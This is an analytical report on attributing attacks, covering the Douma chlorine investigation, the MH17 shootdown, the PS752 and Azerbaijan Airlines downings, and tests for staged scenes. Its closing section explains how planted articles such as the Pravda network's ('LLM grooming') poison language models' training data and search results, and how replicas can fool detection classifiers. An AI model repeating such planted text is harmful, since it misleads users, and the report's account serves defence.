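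Syria and Russia also alleged that armed groups had moved bodies into the building. Footage shows that the bodies were already fully stiff when rescuers carried them out in the early hours of 8 April. According to the IIT, this means the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. That rules out bodies collected over several days, but stiffness alone doesn't exclude people who had died since around midday on the 7th. The lack of wounds makes that less likely, because bombs were what was killing people in Douma that day, and neither the witnesses nor the verified images indicated any blast or shrapnel injuries.

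The gas models explain why most of the dead lay on the first and second floors and on the stairs, although many residents had been sheltering in the basement. Both models used computational fluid dynamics, which divides the air in a building into small cells and calculates the flow between them. In the simulations, escape became practically impossible from the third floor about 20 seconds after the release and from the second floor after 60 seconds. Within three minutes every floor had a lethal concentration. People in Ghouta had learned to climb when they smelled gas because chlorine sinks, but in this case the source was on the roof, so climbing took them towards it.

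The IIT lists the cylinder's filling among the things that varied between simulations, but then states that every simulation released the same amount at the same rate. If the second statement is right, the models show that a fast release from the roof could have killed people in those places, but they don't test how fast the release really was.

### Did the cylinders fall?

The chemical evidence can't show whether a cylinder was dropped or carried in, so the attribution to a helicopter depends mainly on engineering. Henderson's assessment therefore matters more than the arguments about bleach.

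For Location 2, he simulated a drop from at least 500 metres and found that the cylinder should have gone through the balcony floor. Because it hadn't, he concluded that someone had probably laid it in an existing hole. The IIT's experts answered that nothing in his paper justified the 500 metres. His result shows that the cylinder did not fall from that high, but it does not rule out a fall from any lower height. This reply seems to defeat the argument as he made it.

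The IIT's ballistics expert reproduced the hole with the cylinder hitting nose down at 45 degrees and 55 metres per second. Just breaking through the concrete took about 30 metres per second, the speed reached in a fall of about 46 metres without air resistance, and none of the adjacent buildings was taller than the balcony. The steel bars in the concrete bend into the building. The walls lack the fragment marks that a shell exploding at the hole would have left. The cylinder's valve had snapped off, and its paint has a grid pattern matching a metal mesh that lay beside it, as if the cylinder had struck the mesh at speed.

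At Location 4, Henderson found that the cylinder could not have passed through the ceiling with its valve intact. With its metal frame, the cylinder was about 167.5 centimetres long, and the hole was about 166. The IIT's experts replied that the difference is under one per cent and that the tail fins had crumpled on impact, leaving a length of about 150 centimetres. This cylinder had landed almost flat, which explains both the long hole and the intact valve.

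The experts calculated that a cylinder landing flat would need to hit the roof at 50 to 60 metres per second to break it. One neighbouring building was close enough to drop a cylinder from, and it stood about 16 metres higher, which gives a speed of only about 18 metres per second. The IIT also had contractors drop a replica cylinder from that height onto a replica of the roof, and the roof held. This rules out people throwing the cylinder from next door, provided the replica roof was about as strong as the real one.

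Henderson also could not see how a cylinder that came through the ceiling in one corner had ended up on a bed across the room, facing the other way. The IIT proposes that it turned as it fell, hit the floor slowly, bounced and rolled. Its experts call this possible but not proven, and add that any other spot in the room would have been just as unlikely. That last point is fair only if a stager would not have favoured the bed. Someone arranging a convincing scene would more likely have left the cylinder under the hole, so its odd position is little evidence of staging.

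One cylinder landed nose down and the other flat. Both had fins and weighted noses, so they should have pointed downwards after a long fall but would still have been swinging after a short one. In the trajectory simulation, a cylinder pushed tail-first from a helicopter at 175 metres landed flat if its initial angle was 101 degrees and nose down if it was 105. One helicopter could therefore have produced both landings. But the model can produce almost any landing angle, so the match in angle is weak support for a helicopter drop. Impact speed is a better constraint. The damage at Location 4 requires a drop from at least 140 metres above the roof but less than about 1,000, because a cylinder dropped from higher would have hit faster and damaged the bedroom floor too.

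Russia makes a good objection to those heights, saying that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, to avoid ground fire. The IIT also wrote in its first report that flying at about 4,000 metres reduced the risk in daytime. If Russia's rule held that night, the cylinders could not have come from a helicopter. The IIT answers that the aircraft could fly at 1,000 metres or lower and that the attack came after sunset. But sunset was at 18:59, so the first part of the 19:10 to 19:40 window was still twilight. A radar record would show how high the aircraft flew. Without one, the physical damage is better evidence than a general rule about how pilots behaved.

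The IIT also considered whether the cylinders had been launched from the ground. Jaysh al-Islam had paraded a "hell cannon", an improvised mortar that can throw very heavy projectiles. Its projectiles must fit closely in the barrel, but the cylinders had fixed fins much wider than their bodies. Neither cylinder had any trace of a rocket motor.

### Whose helicopter?

Fourteen witnesses put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight observations show five Mi-8/17 helicopters leaving Dumayr air base between 19:00 and 19:23 and five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. The base is 32 kilometres from Douma, at least eight minutes' flight, so these times are consistent with the helicopters flying from one to the other. The OPCW examined seven bases within range and found that only Dumayr was active in that hour. No US-led coalition aircraft were in Douma's airspace that day.

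This leaves two air forces as suspects, because Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria and Russian forces shared the base at Dumayr. The IIT writes only that it received no "conclusive information" that anyone but the Syrian air force flew the helicopters over Douma, which is weaker than showing that Syrians did.

The positive evidence for a Syrian crew is that the Syrian air force had assigned seven of these helicopters to the Tiger Forces at Dumayr. The cylinders' wheeled metal frames also resembled those from chlorine attacks at Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib in February 2018, which the IIT had attributed to Syrian helicopters. One thick metal plate from Douma closely matched one from Saraqib. The IIT made those earlier attributions itself, so they aren't independent confirmation. The evidence for a Syrian crew is good, but weaker than the evidence for a helicopter.

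Syria and Russia argued that a gas attack would have been pointless because the government was already winning. People with knowledge of the surrender talks told the IIT that the attack's pressure on civilians and the threat of more shelling played a key part in Jaysh al-Islam's decision to surrender. Their account contradicts the claim that the attack had no military use, but it doesn't identify who carried it out.

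### What nobody could check

As far as anyone outside Syria can tell, the cylinders no longer exist. In 2018 the Syrian government told the OPCW that it had moved them to a secure place for its own investigation. In July 2021 it reported that an airstrike on a site called al-Nasiriyah had destroyed them a month earlier. Specialists with access to the cylinders could have looked for residue inside, compared the dents with the mesh and the broken concrete, and tried to trace the maker's markings to a buyer. The IIT instead had to work from photographs, the FFM's measurements and the smaller parts that the FFM had brought back.

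Syria also refused the IIT access to the buildings, so the team could not measure the strength of the concrete, on which its drop trials and simulations depend. When the team simulated a stronger roof, the speed needed at Location 4 rose to 72 metres per second, which requires a drop from a greater height and makes hand placement even less plausible. Only a roof much weaker than the replica would support the critics' case, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

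Comparing photographs from 8 April onwards, the IIT found that somebody had rotated the cylinder at Location 2, removed most of its frame and added pieces of cloth before the FFM arrived. It judged the changes immaterial to identifying the perpetrator. That is reasonable for the hole and the chemistry of the basement wood, but conclusions based on the exact position of the cylinder or the objects around it should be treated with caution.

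No one properly examined a third yellow cylinder. Syria took the FFM to a warehouse in Douma that it described as a chemical weapons workshop. The FFM found the cylinder there, along with materials for making explosives, but no sign of chemical weapons production. For safety reasons, it did not sample the cylinder, which had no frame and still had its protective cap. The IIT drew no conclusion about the cylinder. The missing sample matters a little because an armed group with a chlorine cylinder would have had the means to stage an attack with real gas, although it would still have needed a way to drive a cylinder through a roof.

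The critics' strongest complaint is institutional. The IIT belongs to the same organisation whose earlier report they disputed, and the three expert studies that the FFM commissioned are not public. The IIT hired ten outside experts and specialists, several of them new to the case, and sent material to a laboratory that the FFM had not used. But publishing the underlying studies would do more to answer the complaint.

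The evidence as a whole is hard to reconcile with hand placement. The placers would have had to carry two assemblies of nearly 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs under bombardment, find or make suitable holes in two roofs, and release enough gas to kill 43 people. No one has produced a witness to this or an image of it. It would also have been mass murder, which the word "staging" understates. Still, some of the IIT's language is stronger than its evidence. The IIT describes its position fairly when it says it "could not identify any plausible explanation" other than its own, but its claim that the chemical traces "can solely be explained" by gas from the cylinders depends partly on nobody having documented the alternatives.

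### What the OPCW plans to do with AI

The machine analysis in the Douma case was mostly physical simulation. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which a working group of 15 scientists and industry specialists completed that March, describes the organisation's plans for newer tools. None of its 16 recommendations mentions attribution, the FFM or the IIT. The group concentrated on the OPCW's routine work, above all the declarations that member states file about their chemical plants. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit them use non-standard formats, some handwritten.

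A few of the group's proposals come close to investigative work. It wants the OPCW to develop models that interpret spectra, the patterns instruments use to identify chemicals, and to test them with its designated laboratories. It also suggests mining open-source data, though its example is using satellite images to assess terrain and access before an inspection. Another recommendation is to train inspectors and staff of the Office of Special Missions, which handles the Syria work, on simulated scenarios written partly by AI.

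Reference libraries hold only a fraction of existing molecules, so a model that predicts an unrecorded compound's spectrum could help a laboratory identify a trace it would otherwise miss. In the Douma case, however, the difficult part was working out that bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol together pointed to chlorine gas, and the literature of early 2018 contained nothing about that link for a model to learn. The OPCW also warns that an adversary could design a toxic compound that an AI detector would classify as harmless, though a suspect who controlled a site for two weeks might find it easier to tamper with the samples.

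The working group's best idea for attribution comes from its advice on sensors, which is to combine instruments that measure different physical properties because they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The Douma finding is persuasive on similar grounds, since an error in the wood chemistry would not affect the evidence that the steel bars were bent inwards or that helicopters were over the town at the right time.

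### New evidence from Syria

Investigators can now check the old findings in ways the IIT could not in 2023. In 2026, under Syria's new government, undeclared chemical weapons were uncovered, roughly 100,000 documents were handed over, and preparations for trials began.

The weapons show that the old government's declarations to the OPCW were false or incomplete. That is a reason to give its denials less weight, but it doesn't establish who dropped two cylinders on Douma. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that a state has to declare as a weapon only if it intends to use it as one, so a hidden stock of some other chemical would fit either account.

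The documents could be much more specific. A flight log from Dumayr for 7 April 2018 might name the crews and settle whether they were Syrian. An order to fill or load cylinders would help show who above the pilots was responsible. Papers from al-Nasiriyah might show whether the two cylinders were really there in June 2021. The documents could also weaken the finding, for example if the log showed every helicopter above 2,000 metres. If nobody has rebuilt the two roofs, engineers could at last measure the concrete.

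Documents need the same scrutiny as the missile parts at Minab. Syria's new leaders fought the old government and have an interest in proving its crimes, so investigators have to establish where each file came from and what is missing from the collection. Language models can translate and search a large archive far faster than people. The working group's rules for declarations would suit this work well, since they call for keeping every original unaltered, having a qualified person check each translation and recording every change. A search that finds no order for Douma would be weak evidence that none existed, because officials may have destroyed the order, given it by telephone or used a code word that the model didn't recognise.

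Courts will need more evidence than the IIT did. The team passes its material to a UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors, who will have to prove what a particular person did and knew, as well as which unit's helicopter dropped a cylinder. Defence lawyers will also be able to put Henderson's questions to the experts in person.

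## Attributing the shooting down of an aircraft

Airliners are much better documented than the helicopters over Douma, for which the OPCW had no radar record of altitude. They carry two flight recorders, and controllers in several countries follow them on radar. A shootdown is still hard to attribute because the missile explodes kilometres above the ground, the wreckage falls far from the launch site, and the launcher can drive away within minutes. Investigators therefore use the damage to the aircraft to calculate where the missile came from, and photos and videos from nearby roads to follow a launcher to that area.

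Flight MH17 is the most thoroughly investigated shootdown. On 17 July 2014 the Boeing 777 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, 10.1 kilometres above eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. Both flight recorders stopped at 13:20:03 UTC (16:20 local time).

### From holes in the cockpit to an area on the map

The voice recorder captured no alarm and no worried remark from the crew. In the last 20 milliseconds of the recording, it picked up a 2.3-millisecond sound wave from outside the aircraft, above and to the left of the cockpit, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *MH17 Crash*. The Board also ruled out metal fatigue, a fuel tank explosion, a bomb on board, lightning and a meteor.

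Investigators identified the weapon from the damage. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR counted more than 350 hits on the cockpit wreckage and estimated over 800 in total (*Investigation of the impact damage due to high-energy objects on the wreckage*, 2015). The holes were 6 to 14 millimetres across and regularly spaced, which indicates a warhead packed with ready-made fragments. An aircraft's cannon would have made fewer holes in a different pattern, and the small R-60 air-to-air missile would have done less damage. Some fragments in the cockpit were shaped like a bow tie, which is one of the three shapes among the roughly 7,800 fragments in the Buk's 9N314M warhead. When Russia objected that the Dutch Safety Board's draft had not refuted an air-to-air missile, the Board replied that no other warhead it had identified contained that shape (*Appendix V consultation part A*).

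The edges of the damaged area also show the missile's direction. When such a warhead explodes at rest, its fragments fly out sideways in a ring. A moving missile adds its own speed to each fragment, so the ring leans forward. If a fragment leaves sideways at 2,000 metres per second and the missile is flying at 700, the fragment's path tilts forward by about 19 degrees (the arctangent of 700/2,000). Changing the missile's speed or heading therefore moves the boundary between holed and undamaged skin. NLR adjusted the missile's speed, heading and burst position in a computer model until the simulated boundary matched the real one. The best match was a warhead exploding just under five metres from the tip of the airliner's nose, on a missile flying almost head-on at about 700 metres per second.

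NLR then simulated launches from a grid of points on the ground and kept the points from which a Buk missile could arrive at roughly that speed and angle. It allowed a range around the best match because the match was uncertain. The remaining points covered about 320 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle 20 kilometres across. The Board could not narrow this area to an exact launch position, and assigning blame was not its job. NLR used physical simulation, and its report describes no use of AI.

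### The manufacturer's rival calculation

Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, drew a different conclusion from the same wreckage. It calculated that the missile crossed the airliner's path at about 72 degrees, which would move the launch area some 20 kilometres west, to villages near Zaroshchenske. The fullest version of its argument is in the Russian Federation's *Rejoinder* (2023), a filing at the International Court of Justice. The company relied on the density of the holes, on damage to the left wing and engine, and on cuts through the airframe that it attributed to the thickest part of the fragment spray. According to Defense News' *Russian firm offers alternative to findings on downing of jet* (2015), the company could not find a retired Boeing 777 for a test, so it detonated a missile beside an Il-86 airliner and reported that the holes did not match MH17's.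 But the missile was stationary, so the company still had to calculate how far a moving missile's speed would tilt the fragments forward.

The company's second argument was that a Russian civil radar had recorded nothing approaching the airliner from the launch area identified by Dutch investigators. This would matter if the radar could reliably detect a small missile in flight for less than a minute. Russian air traffic control had also told the Dutch Safety Board earlier that it hadn't stored the raw recordings.

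The Dutch court that later tried the case accepted Almaz-Antey's expertise but not its independence. It would still have given weight to a calculation that others could reproduce. Experts from NLR and the Belgian Royal Military Academy agreed that they could not reproduce the company's calculation because it had not disclosed its methods clearly enough. The lack of reproducibility is a better reason for rejecting the calculation than the company's ownership.

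Even if Almaz-Antey had calculated the launch area correctly, that would not have shown that Ukrainian forces fired the missile. Bellingcat's *Zaroshchens'ke Revisited* (2016) compared the company's proposed launch areas with front-line maps, satellite images and press reports, and concluded that forces on the Russian side controlled them. Some of that evidence dates from days after the crash, such as a BBC report filmed in one of the villages on 24 July. The areas Almaz-Antey proposed in October 2015 also conflicted with earlier Russian evidence, because they did not include the spot near Zaroshchenske where satellite pictures published by the Russian Defence Ministry supposedly showed Ukrainian Buks on 17 July.

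### Following the launcher

The launcher was easier to trace than the missile because a Buk launcher is a large tracked vehicle that carries four missiles and its own radar, and it usually travels long distances on a trailer. On 17 July, people along the road photographed or filmed one in Donetsk, Makiivka, Zuhres and Torez, on a Volvo truck with a white cab. Later images showed it driving south from Snizhne on its own tracks. A video filmed in Luhansk early the next morning showed it with one missile missing.

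Bellingcat's volunteers geolocated these images and then looked for the same vehicle in earlier posts. They believed they had found it in videos, posted by Russians in late June, of a convoy from the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) called the evidence that separatists had a Buk that day "undeniable", but presented the link to the convoy as a belief. The lower confidence in the link was appropriate because it depended on telling one Buk from another.

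The middle digit of the vehicle's three-digit number had worn away, leaving 3x2. The 3 denotes the brigade's third battalion, so the candidates were 312, 322 and 332. Bellingcat's *The lost digit* (2016) compared them using the side skirts, the thin panels above the tracks. Knocks and scrapes bend these panels differently on each vehicle, giving each one a distinctive outline. The outline and other marks pointed to 332.

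A comparison limited to three candidates will always produce a closest match, even if none of them is the real vehicle. The identification is convincing because several unrelated marks agree and the visible digits fit the same brigade. The Joint Investigation Team, the Dutch-led criminal inquiry, identified the same brigade after reconstructing the convoy's route from social media posts and satellite images. RFE/RL reported that the last images of the convoy date from 25 June, about 25 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, so the videos cannot show where the launcher was for the next three weeks.

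This was manual work on public posts, and nothing in Bellingcat's reports suggests that AI identified the launcher. A detector could help with such a search today, and a Buk on a trailer would be easier to detect than the missile remnants at Minab because it is intact and there are plenty of photographs to train on.

### What the court needed beyond the videos

On 17 November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko in their absence of bringing down the aircraft and murdering the 298 people on board, and sentenced them to life imprisonment. Girkin was the separatists' military commander, and the other two were his subordinates. The court acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov.

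The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) describes how photos of a smoke trail helped locate the launch site. One series was taken from a balcony in Torez, and an unknown photographer took two other photos from the centre of Snizhne. Each set gives only a direction, but the two lines cross just west of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images of a field there show a scorched corner and wide vehicle tracks that were absent on 16 July and present by 20 or 21 July.

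A separatist fighter known as M58 gave evidence of the launch that no image could provide. He testified that he heard a tracked vehicle and then a loud explosion, saw a missile zigzag upwards, and afterwards saw a Buk with one missile missing. He described his comrades' joy turning to horror when they learned that the aircraft was civilian. His accounts of times and distances varied between interviews, so the court gave those details little weight, but it accepted his account of the launch, which he was unlikely to have misremembered.

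| Question | What open sources contributed | What other evidence contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapon? | Photographs of the holes in the wreckage | Fragments from a crew member's body and from the cockpit, which laboratories matched to a Buk |
| Where was the launch? | Smoke-trail photos and satellite images | M58's testimony, the Torez photographer's camera, and calls directing a Buk to "Pervomaiske" |
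| How did the launcher get there? | Photos and videos along the road | Calls between the escorts, and phone-mast data that matched the route |
| Where did it come from? | The June convoy and the matched side skirts | Calls indicating that it crossed from Russia on the night of 16 to 17 July |
| Who arranged the transport? | Little | Calls by Dubinskiy and Kharchenko |
| Who fired, and on whose order? | Nothing conclusive | Nothing conclusive |

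Open sources alone could therefore establish that a Buk was on the road in separatist territory and make a strong case that it was Russian. They could not establish who was in charge of it, and the convictions depended heavily on the intercepts. Many of these came from Ukraine's security service, which had an interest in the outcome. The phone-mast data were a good check on them because a forger would also have needed phones that moved along the route at the right times. Experts from countries outside the conflict found no sign of tampering, and the court considered it inconceivable that anyone could have forged so many kinds of evidence so quickly and consistently.

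The court could not establish who the crew were, who ordered the launch or why, though it thought the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. That was plausible because someone had shot down a Ukrainian Su-25 jet in the region the day before (Bellingcat, 2016). The court also found that Russia had exercised overall control over the separatists from mid-May 2014, but as a criminal court it could not convict a state.

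On 12 May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) upheld a claim by the Netherlands and Australia that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention's rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The Council is made up of government representatives, and it was deciding a treaty dispute between states, not a criminal case. Russia has since appealed to the International Court of Justice, according to Particle News' *Russia fails to reclaim ICAO Council seat*.

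The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 9 July 2025 that Russia was responsible for the downing. It also held Russia responsible for the relatives' additional suffering, caused by its denials of involvement and obstruction of the investigations (Government of the Netherlands, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2025). The judges did not need to settle whether Russian soldiers or separatists had fired, because they held Russia answerable for both. A finding against a state can therefore be firm even when the crew has not been identified. The ruling came almost eleven years after the downing, whereas Bellingcat had published the launcher's route within four months.

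### The satellite pictures and error level analysis

Four days after the crash, the Russian Defence Ministry presented satellite pictures to suggest that Ukraine had fired the missile. One supposedly showed that a Buk had left a Ukrainian base by 17 July, and another showed launchers in a field near Zaroshchenske. In May 2015, Bellingcat's *Forensic analysis of satellite images* (2015) stated that its analysis "clearly and undoubtedly" demonstrated that the pictures' dates were false. Part of its case relied on error level analysis, which provides much weaker evidence than that wording suggests.

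JPEG shrinks a picture by dividing it into small blocks and rounding the numbers that describe the detail in each one. If it rounds to the nearest ten, a value of 37 becomes 40, and saving the file again with the same rounding leaves the 40 unchanged. A patch pasted in from an uncompressed picture might still contain a 37, which would change by three when the file is saved. Error level analysis saves the picture again at a known quality, subtracts one version from the other and displays the differences as brightness. A patch with a different compression history may therefore stand out.

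But other things also affect the brightness. Sharp edges and fine texture change more than smooth areas such as cloud, even in an untouched picture. Resizing an image, adding a caption or saving it several times can create or erase differences. The method measures how much each area changes when someone saves the file again, so it can't date a photograph or distinguish an honest label from a forged vehicle.

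Bellingcat treated differences around clouds and vehicles as signs of digital alteration. DW's *Fake MH17 satellite pics* reports Bellingcat's conclusion that parts of the Zaroshchenske picture had been altered "with a high degree of probability". Jens Kriese, a German image forensics specialist, told *Der Spiegel* that Bellingcat's approach was "not very robust". His remarks circulated widely among Bellingcat's opponents, including the blog ballingcat-moses (2015).

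Better software did not end the argument. In 2016 the arms control researchers Dill, Lewis and colleagues ran the pictures through Tungstène, a professional forensics package, and concluded that they had been heavily altered. According to Parry's *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (2016), Neal Krawetz, who founded the website Bellingcat had used for its error level analysis, called their report "outright fraud". Readers without training in image forensics had no good way to judge who was right.

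A comparison with dated images was much easier to check. The American company DigitalGlobe had photographed the same Ukrainian base on 17 July. Bellingcat (2015) calculated that DigitalGlobe's image was taken within 36 minutes of the time on the Russian picture, whether that time was Kyiv or Moscow time. Vegetation and vehicles on the ground differed between the two, and the Russian picture resembled the site in early June. Trees and worn grass could not have changed that much in 36 minutes, so the date on the Russian picture was wrong. Anyone with the two images could repeat the comparison, and it did not depend on how the files had been saved.

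Bellingcat was right about the dates but claimed more certainty than error level analysis could support. The weak method gave critics an easy target and drew attention away from the stronger evidence. Software that highlights suspicious areas in colour, including newer AI detectors, can lead analysts to make the same mistake. The false dates don't by themselves show who fired, since a government might fabricate evidence to protect an ally, but they did justify distrust of the other material Russia supplied. The Hague court noted that such material had repeatedly proved forged or showed clear signs of tampering.

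### Two cases that moved faster

Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 crashed minutes after leaving Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on alert. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. Ukraine's embassy in Tehran at first attributed the crash to engine failure too, then withdrew the statement.

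On 9 January Canada's prime minister said that intelligence from several sources indicated that an Iranian surface-to-air missile had shot down the aircraft. The same day *The New York Times* published a video of a streak of light meeting an aircraft, and investigators geolocated it to Parand, a town near the airport. The bang reached the camera about ten seconds after the flash, which puts the explosion a little over three kilometres away. Photographs of a missile's nose section also circulated, but they were weak evidence because nobody could establish where they had been taken. Iran admitted on 11 January that its forces had shot the aircraft down by mistake. A second video, published three days later, showed two missiles. Iranian investigators later reported that the missile crew had moved its launcher without realigning it, so the airliner appeared to be approaching from the wrong direction.

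The video and the intelligence identified the weapon within two days, and on the third day the admission established who had fired it. Possession was a much stronger argument here than in the MH17 case, because only Iran operated air defences around Tehran, while both armies in eastern Ukraine had access to Buks.

Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 was also over territory where one state controlled the air defences. On 25 December 2024 the Embraer 190 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian forces were repelling Ukrainian drones. After something damaged its controls, the crew flew it across the Caspian Sea, and it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's aviation authority first suggested a bird strike, but footage from the same day showed many small holes in the tail. Survivors described bangs outside the aircraft, and a passenger filmed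 damage in the cabin during the flight.

Within about a day, unnamed Azerbaijani officials told journalists that a Russian Pantsir air defence system was responsible. On 28 December President Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, for the fact that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but he did not say that Russia had fired. The next day Aliyev said publicly that ground fire from Russia had hit the aircraft unintentionally. Kazakhstan's preliminary report in February 2025 described damage from external metal objects but did not name a weapon or a responsible party.

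The fuller admission came on 9 October 2025, when Putin told Aliyev that two Russian missiles aimed at a drone had exploded about ten metres from the airliner. He suggested that missile debris, rather than warhead fragments, had probably struck it. That distinction matters less than it sounds because anti-aircraft missiles are designed to explode near their targets, as the one that destroyed MH17 did.

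The holes in the tail had supported the central finding since the first day, and neither that finding nor the one on flight 752 depended on AI. Russia took nine and a half months to confirm the finding in Azerbaijan's case. Its admission did not establish which crew had fired or why the airspace had not been closed in time.

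## Testing whether a scene or record was staged

Staging means arranging or altering a scene, a recording or a record so that investigators blame the wrong party. The falsely dated satellite pictures that Russia presented after MH17 are an example. Someone can also fake an attack on their own side, plant or remove objects at the site of a real attack, fabricate a recording or document, or publish text online for automated systems to find and repeat. It helps to know which kind is alleged, because a faked video and a planted missile fin leave different traces.

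### What people have staged

Two of the four appeared in the days before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 22 February, reports from separatist-held eastern Ukraine blamed the Ukrainian army for a roadside bomb that had supposedly killed three civilians. Journalists and activists filmed the burnt bodies in a vehicle, and one skull had a series of straight cuts. Bellingcat consulted an explosive weapons expert and forensic pathologists. Waters recounts in *Belling the cat. Metadata and manipulation* that they all concluded the details did not fit a bomb but did fit bodies that had undergone an autopsy before they burned in the car. A still that Bellingcat (2022) published shows holes in the side of one vehicle, as a viewer would expect after a bomb, so whoever staged the attack seems to have considered how the car should look but overlooked the cuts in the skull.

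The fabricated recordings came four days earlier, on 18 February, when the separatist leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk announced that they were evacuating civilians to Russia, citing Ukrainian aggression. The Donetsk leader, Denis Pushilin, said "today, on February 18" in his video. Most platforms delete a file's metadata, which records when and how the file was made, but Telegram sometimes keeps it. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that the metadata dated both leaders' videos to 16 February.

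The Donetsk separatists also released a video that day, supposedly from a body camera worn by Polish-speaking saboteurs who had tried to blow up a container of chlorine at a sewage works in Horlivka. The file dated from 8 February, well before the reported attack, and Euromaidan Press (2022) adds that it had been stored in a folder created on 4 February. Online investigators traced the sound of explosions in the video to footage of a Finnish military exercise. The Russian news agency RIA attributed the footage to a saboteur's camera, but its own reporter called it the militia's footage.

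Removing evidence can take a lot of work. Reuters (2025) found that Bashar al-Assad's government had moved thousands of bodies from a mass grave at Qutayfah, near Damascus, to a hidden site in the desert. Reporters and forensic geologists compared the soil at the two sites using composite images made from thousands of drone photographs. The comparison supports the finding, but confirming it scientifically would take soil samples from both graves.

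Between 2002 and 2008, Colombian soldiers killed civilians and planted objects to present them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Colombia's transitional justice court has counted at least 6,402 victims. Some of the bodies were dressed in neatly pressed camouflage and clean boots several sizes too big. The soldiers did not deny the killings, so the staging misled investigators about who the victims were rather than who killed them.

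The newest kind of staging happens online, with no physical scene. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of pro-Russian websites now usually called the Pravda network. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood language models' training data than to reach human readers.

### Five tests for staging

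People who stage a scene prepare for the checks they expect, so the most useful traces are those they had no reason to think about. The autopsy cuts and the oversized boots both exposed a staged scene. At Douma, the same reasoning suggested that the scene was genuine, because nobody could have planted a chemical signature that chemists had not yet discovered.

Such traces aren't proof, because odd details often have ordinary causes. On 21 February 2022 Russia broadcast a Security Council meeting that had supposedly taken place at 17:00, but the participants' watches read about noon, which is good evidence that the stated time was false. At the ceremony where President Putin then recognised the two separatist republics, the watches read about 10:15, and the stream went out at about 22:36. These watches aren't good evidence of a false time, because an analogue watch looks the same at 10:15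 in the morning and evening, and the signing may have happened twenty minutes before the broadcast.

A second test is whether sources that could not have coordinated agree. This protects well against a fabricated recording, but much less well against a real explosion that someone set off on their own side. If a government bombs its own clinic, neighbours can truthfully report the blast without knowing who planned it.

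The third test is to estimate how many people and hours a hoax would need and compare that with the time available, which runs from the last independent sighting of the scene to the first footage of the aftermath. In the clinic case, one person could have dropped a fin in the yard in a minute and had all night to do it, so the test can't exclude a planted fin. Wrecking the building to look like a missile strike would have taken explosives and people who knew where to put them, and the neighbours would have had to notice none of it. The test is therefore persuasive only when a hoax would have been a large job with little time to do it, as with the cylinders at Douma.

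The graves at Qutayfah are a good reason to distrust the common argument that somebody would have talked if a scene had been staged. Moving thousands of bodies must have involved many drivers, diggers and guards, yet the transfer did not become public until October 2025, ten months after Assad fell.

Timing is the fourth test. A file created before the event it supposedly shows can't be a genuine record of that event, but a later creation date may only mean that the file is a copy. Metadata can be wrong, because people can edit it and device clocks drift. Neither explanation fits the evacuation videos well. A faulty clock would have had to affect both leaders' videos in the same way, and the separatists had no reason to backdate videos that the earlier date would discredit. Time zones can't account for the two-day gap either, because they never differ by more than 26 hours.

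The last test is to check who controlled the site. In March 2023, pro-Russian accounts circulated dashcam footage of Ukrainian-speaking soldiers, in what looked like Ukrainian uniforms, harassing a woman. Bellingcat's *How Online Investigators Proved Video of Ukrainian Soldiers Harassing Woman was Staged* (2023) describes how geolocation placed the scene deep in Russian-held territory. A small team of saboteurs might operate there, but it would be much less likely to stop a car openly in uniform.

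Control of a site is weak evidence of staging on its own, however, because most real attacks hit places that the victims' side controls. Iran would have controlled the compound at Minab no matter who fired. Control is stronger evidence when one party had sole access to a site for days and then produced an object that appears in no earlier image.

All five tests look more reliable than they are, because the staged incidents that investigators know about are the ones that failed. Waters calls the fakes of February 2022 amateurish, and a more careful forger would not have left the dates in the files. Finding no sign of staging is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. But Waters judges that the vast majority of conflict footage online is legitimate, so a clip with no sign of staging is still probably genuine.

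### Objects and articles meant for machines

A classifier that searches thousands of clips for a missile fin can recognize the fin but can't determine how it got there. If someone plants a real fin beside a clinic that was hit, the classifier will correctly flag it, but an editor would be wrong to treat that flag as evidence about the strike. A good replica might also be flagged, because developers such as VFRAME train detectors on 3D-printed replicas, and a replica realistic enough for training may well be realistic enough to trigger a detector.

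Published false-alarm rates don't cover planted objects, because they describe objects that resemble the target by chance. An object chosen for its resemblance could trigger the classifier nearly every time. There seems to be no well-documented case so far of anyone planting an object to fool an investigator's classifier, but an analyst can look for warning signs. A planted object may be cleaner or more complete than a fragment from an explosion, the ground around it may be undamaged, and all the pictures of it may come from one account. A near-perfect match is a reason to check for these signs, especially if the weapon normally breaks into small pieces.

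Planted text can reach a chatbot through its training data or through live search. Developers train language models on web pages, which may include planted articles. Researchers call planting articles for this purpose "LLM grooming". *TildeOpen LLM* describes one defence, in which a developer filtered the Pravda sites out of its training data. Many chatbots also look up web pages before they answer. For a new attack, only live search matters much, since the model finished training before the attack happened.

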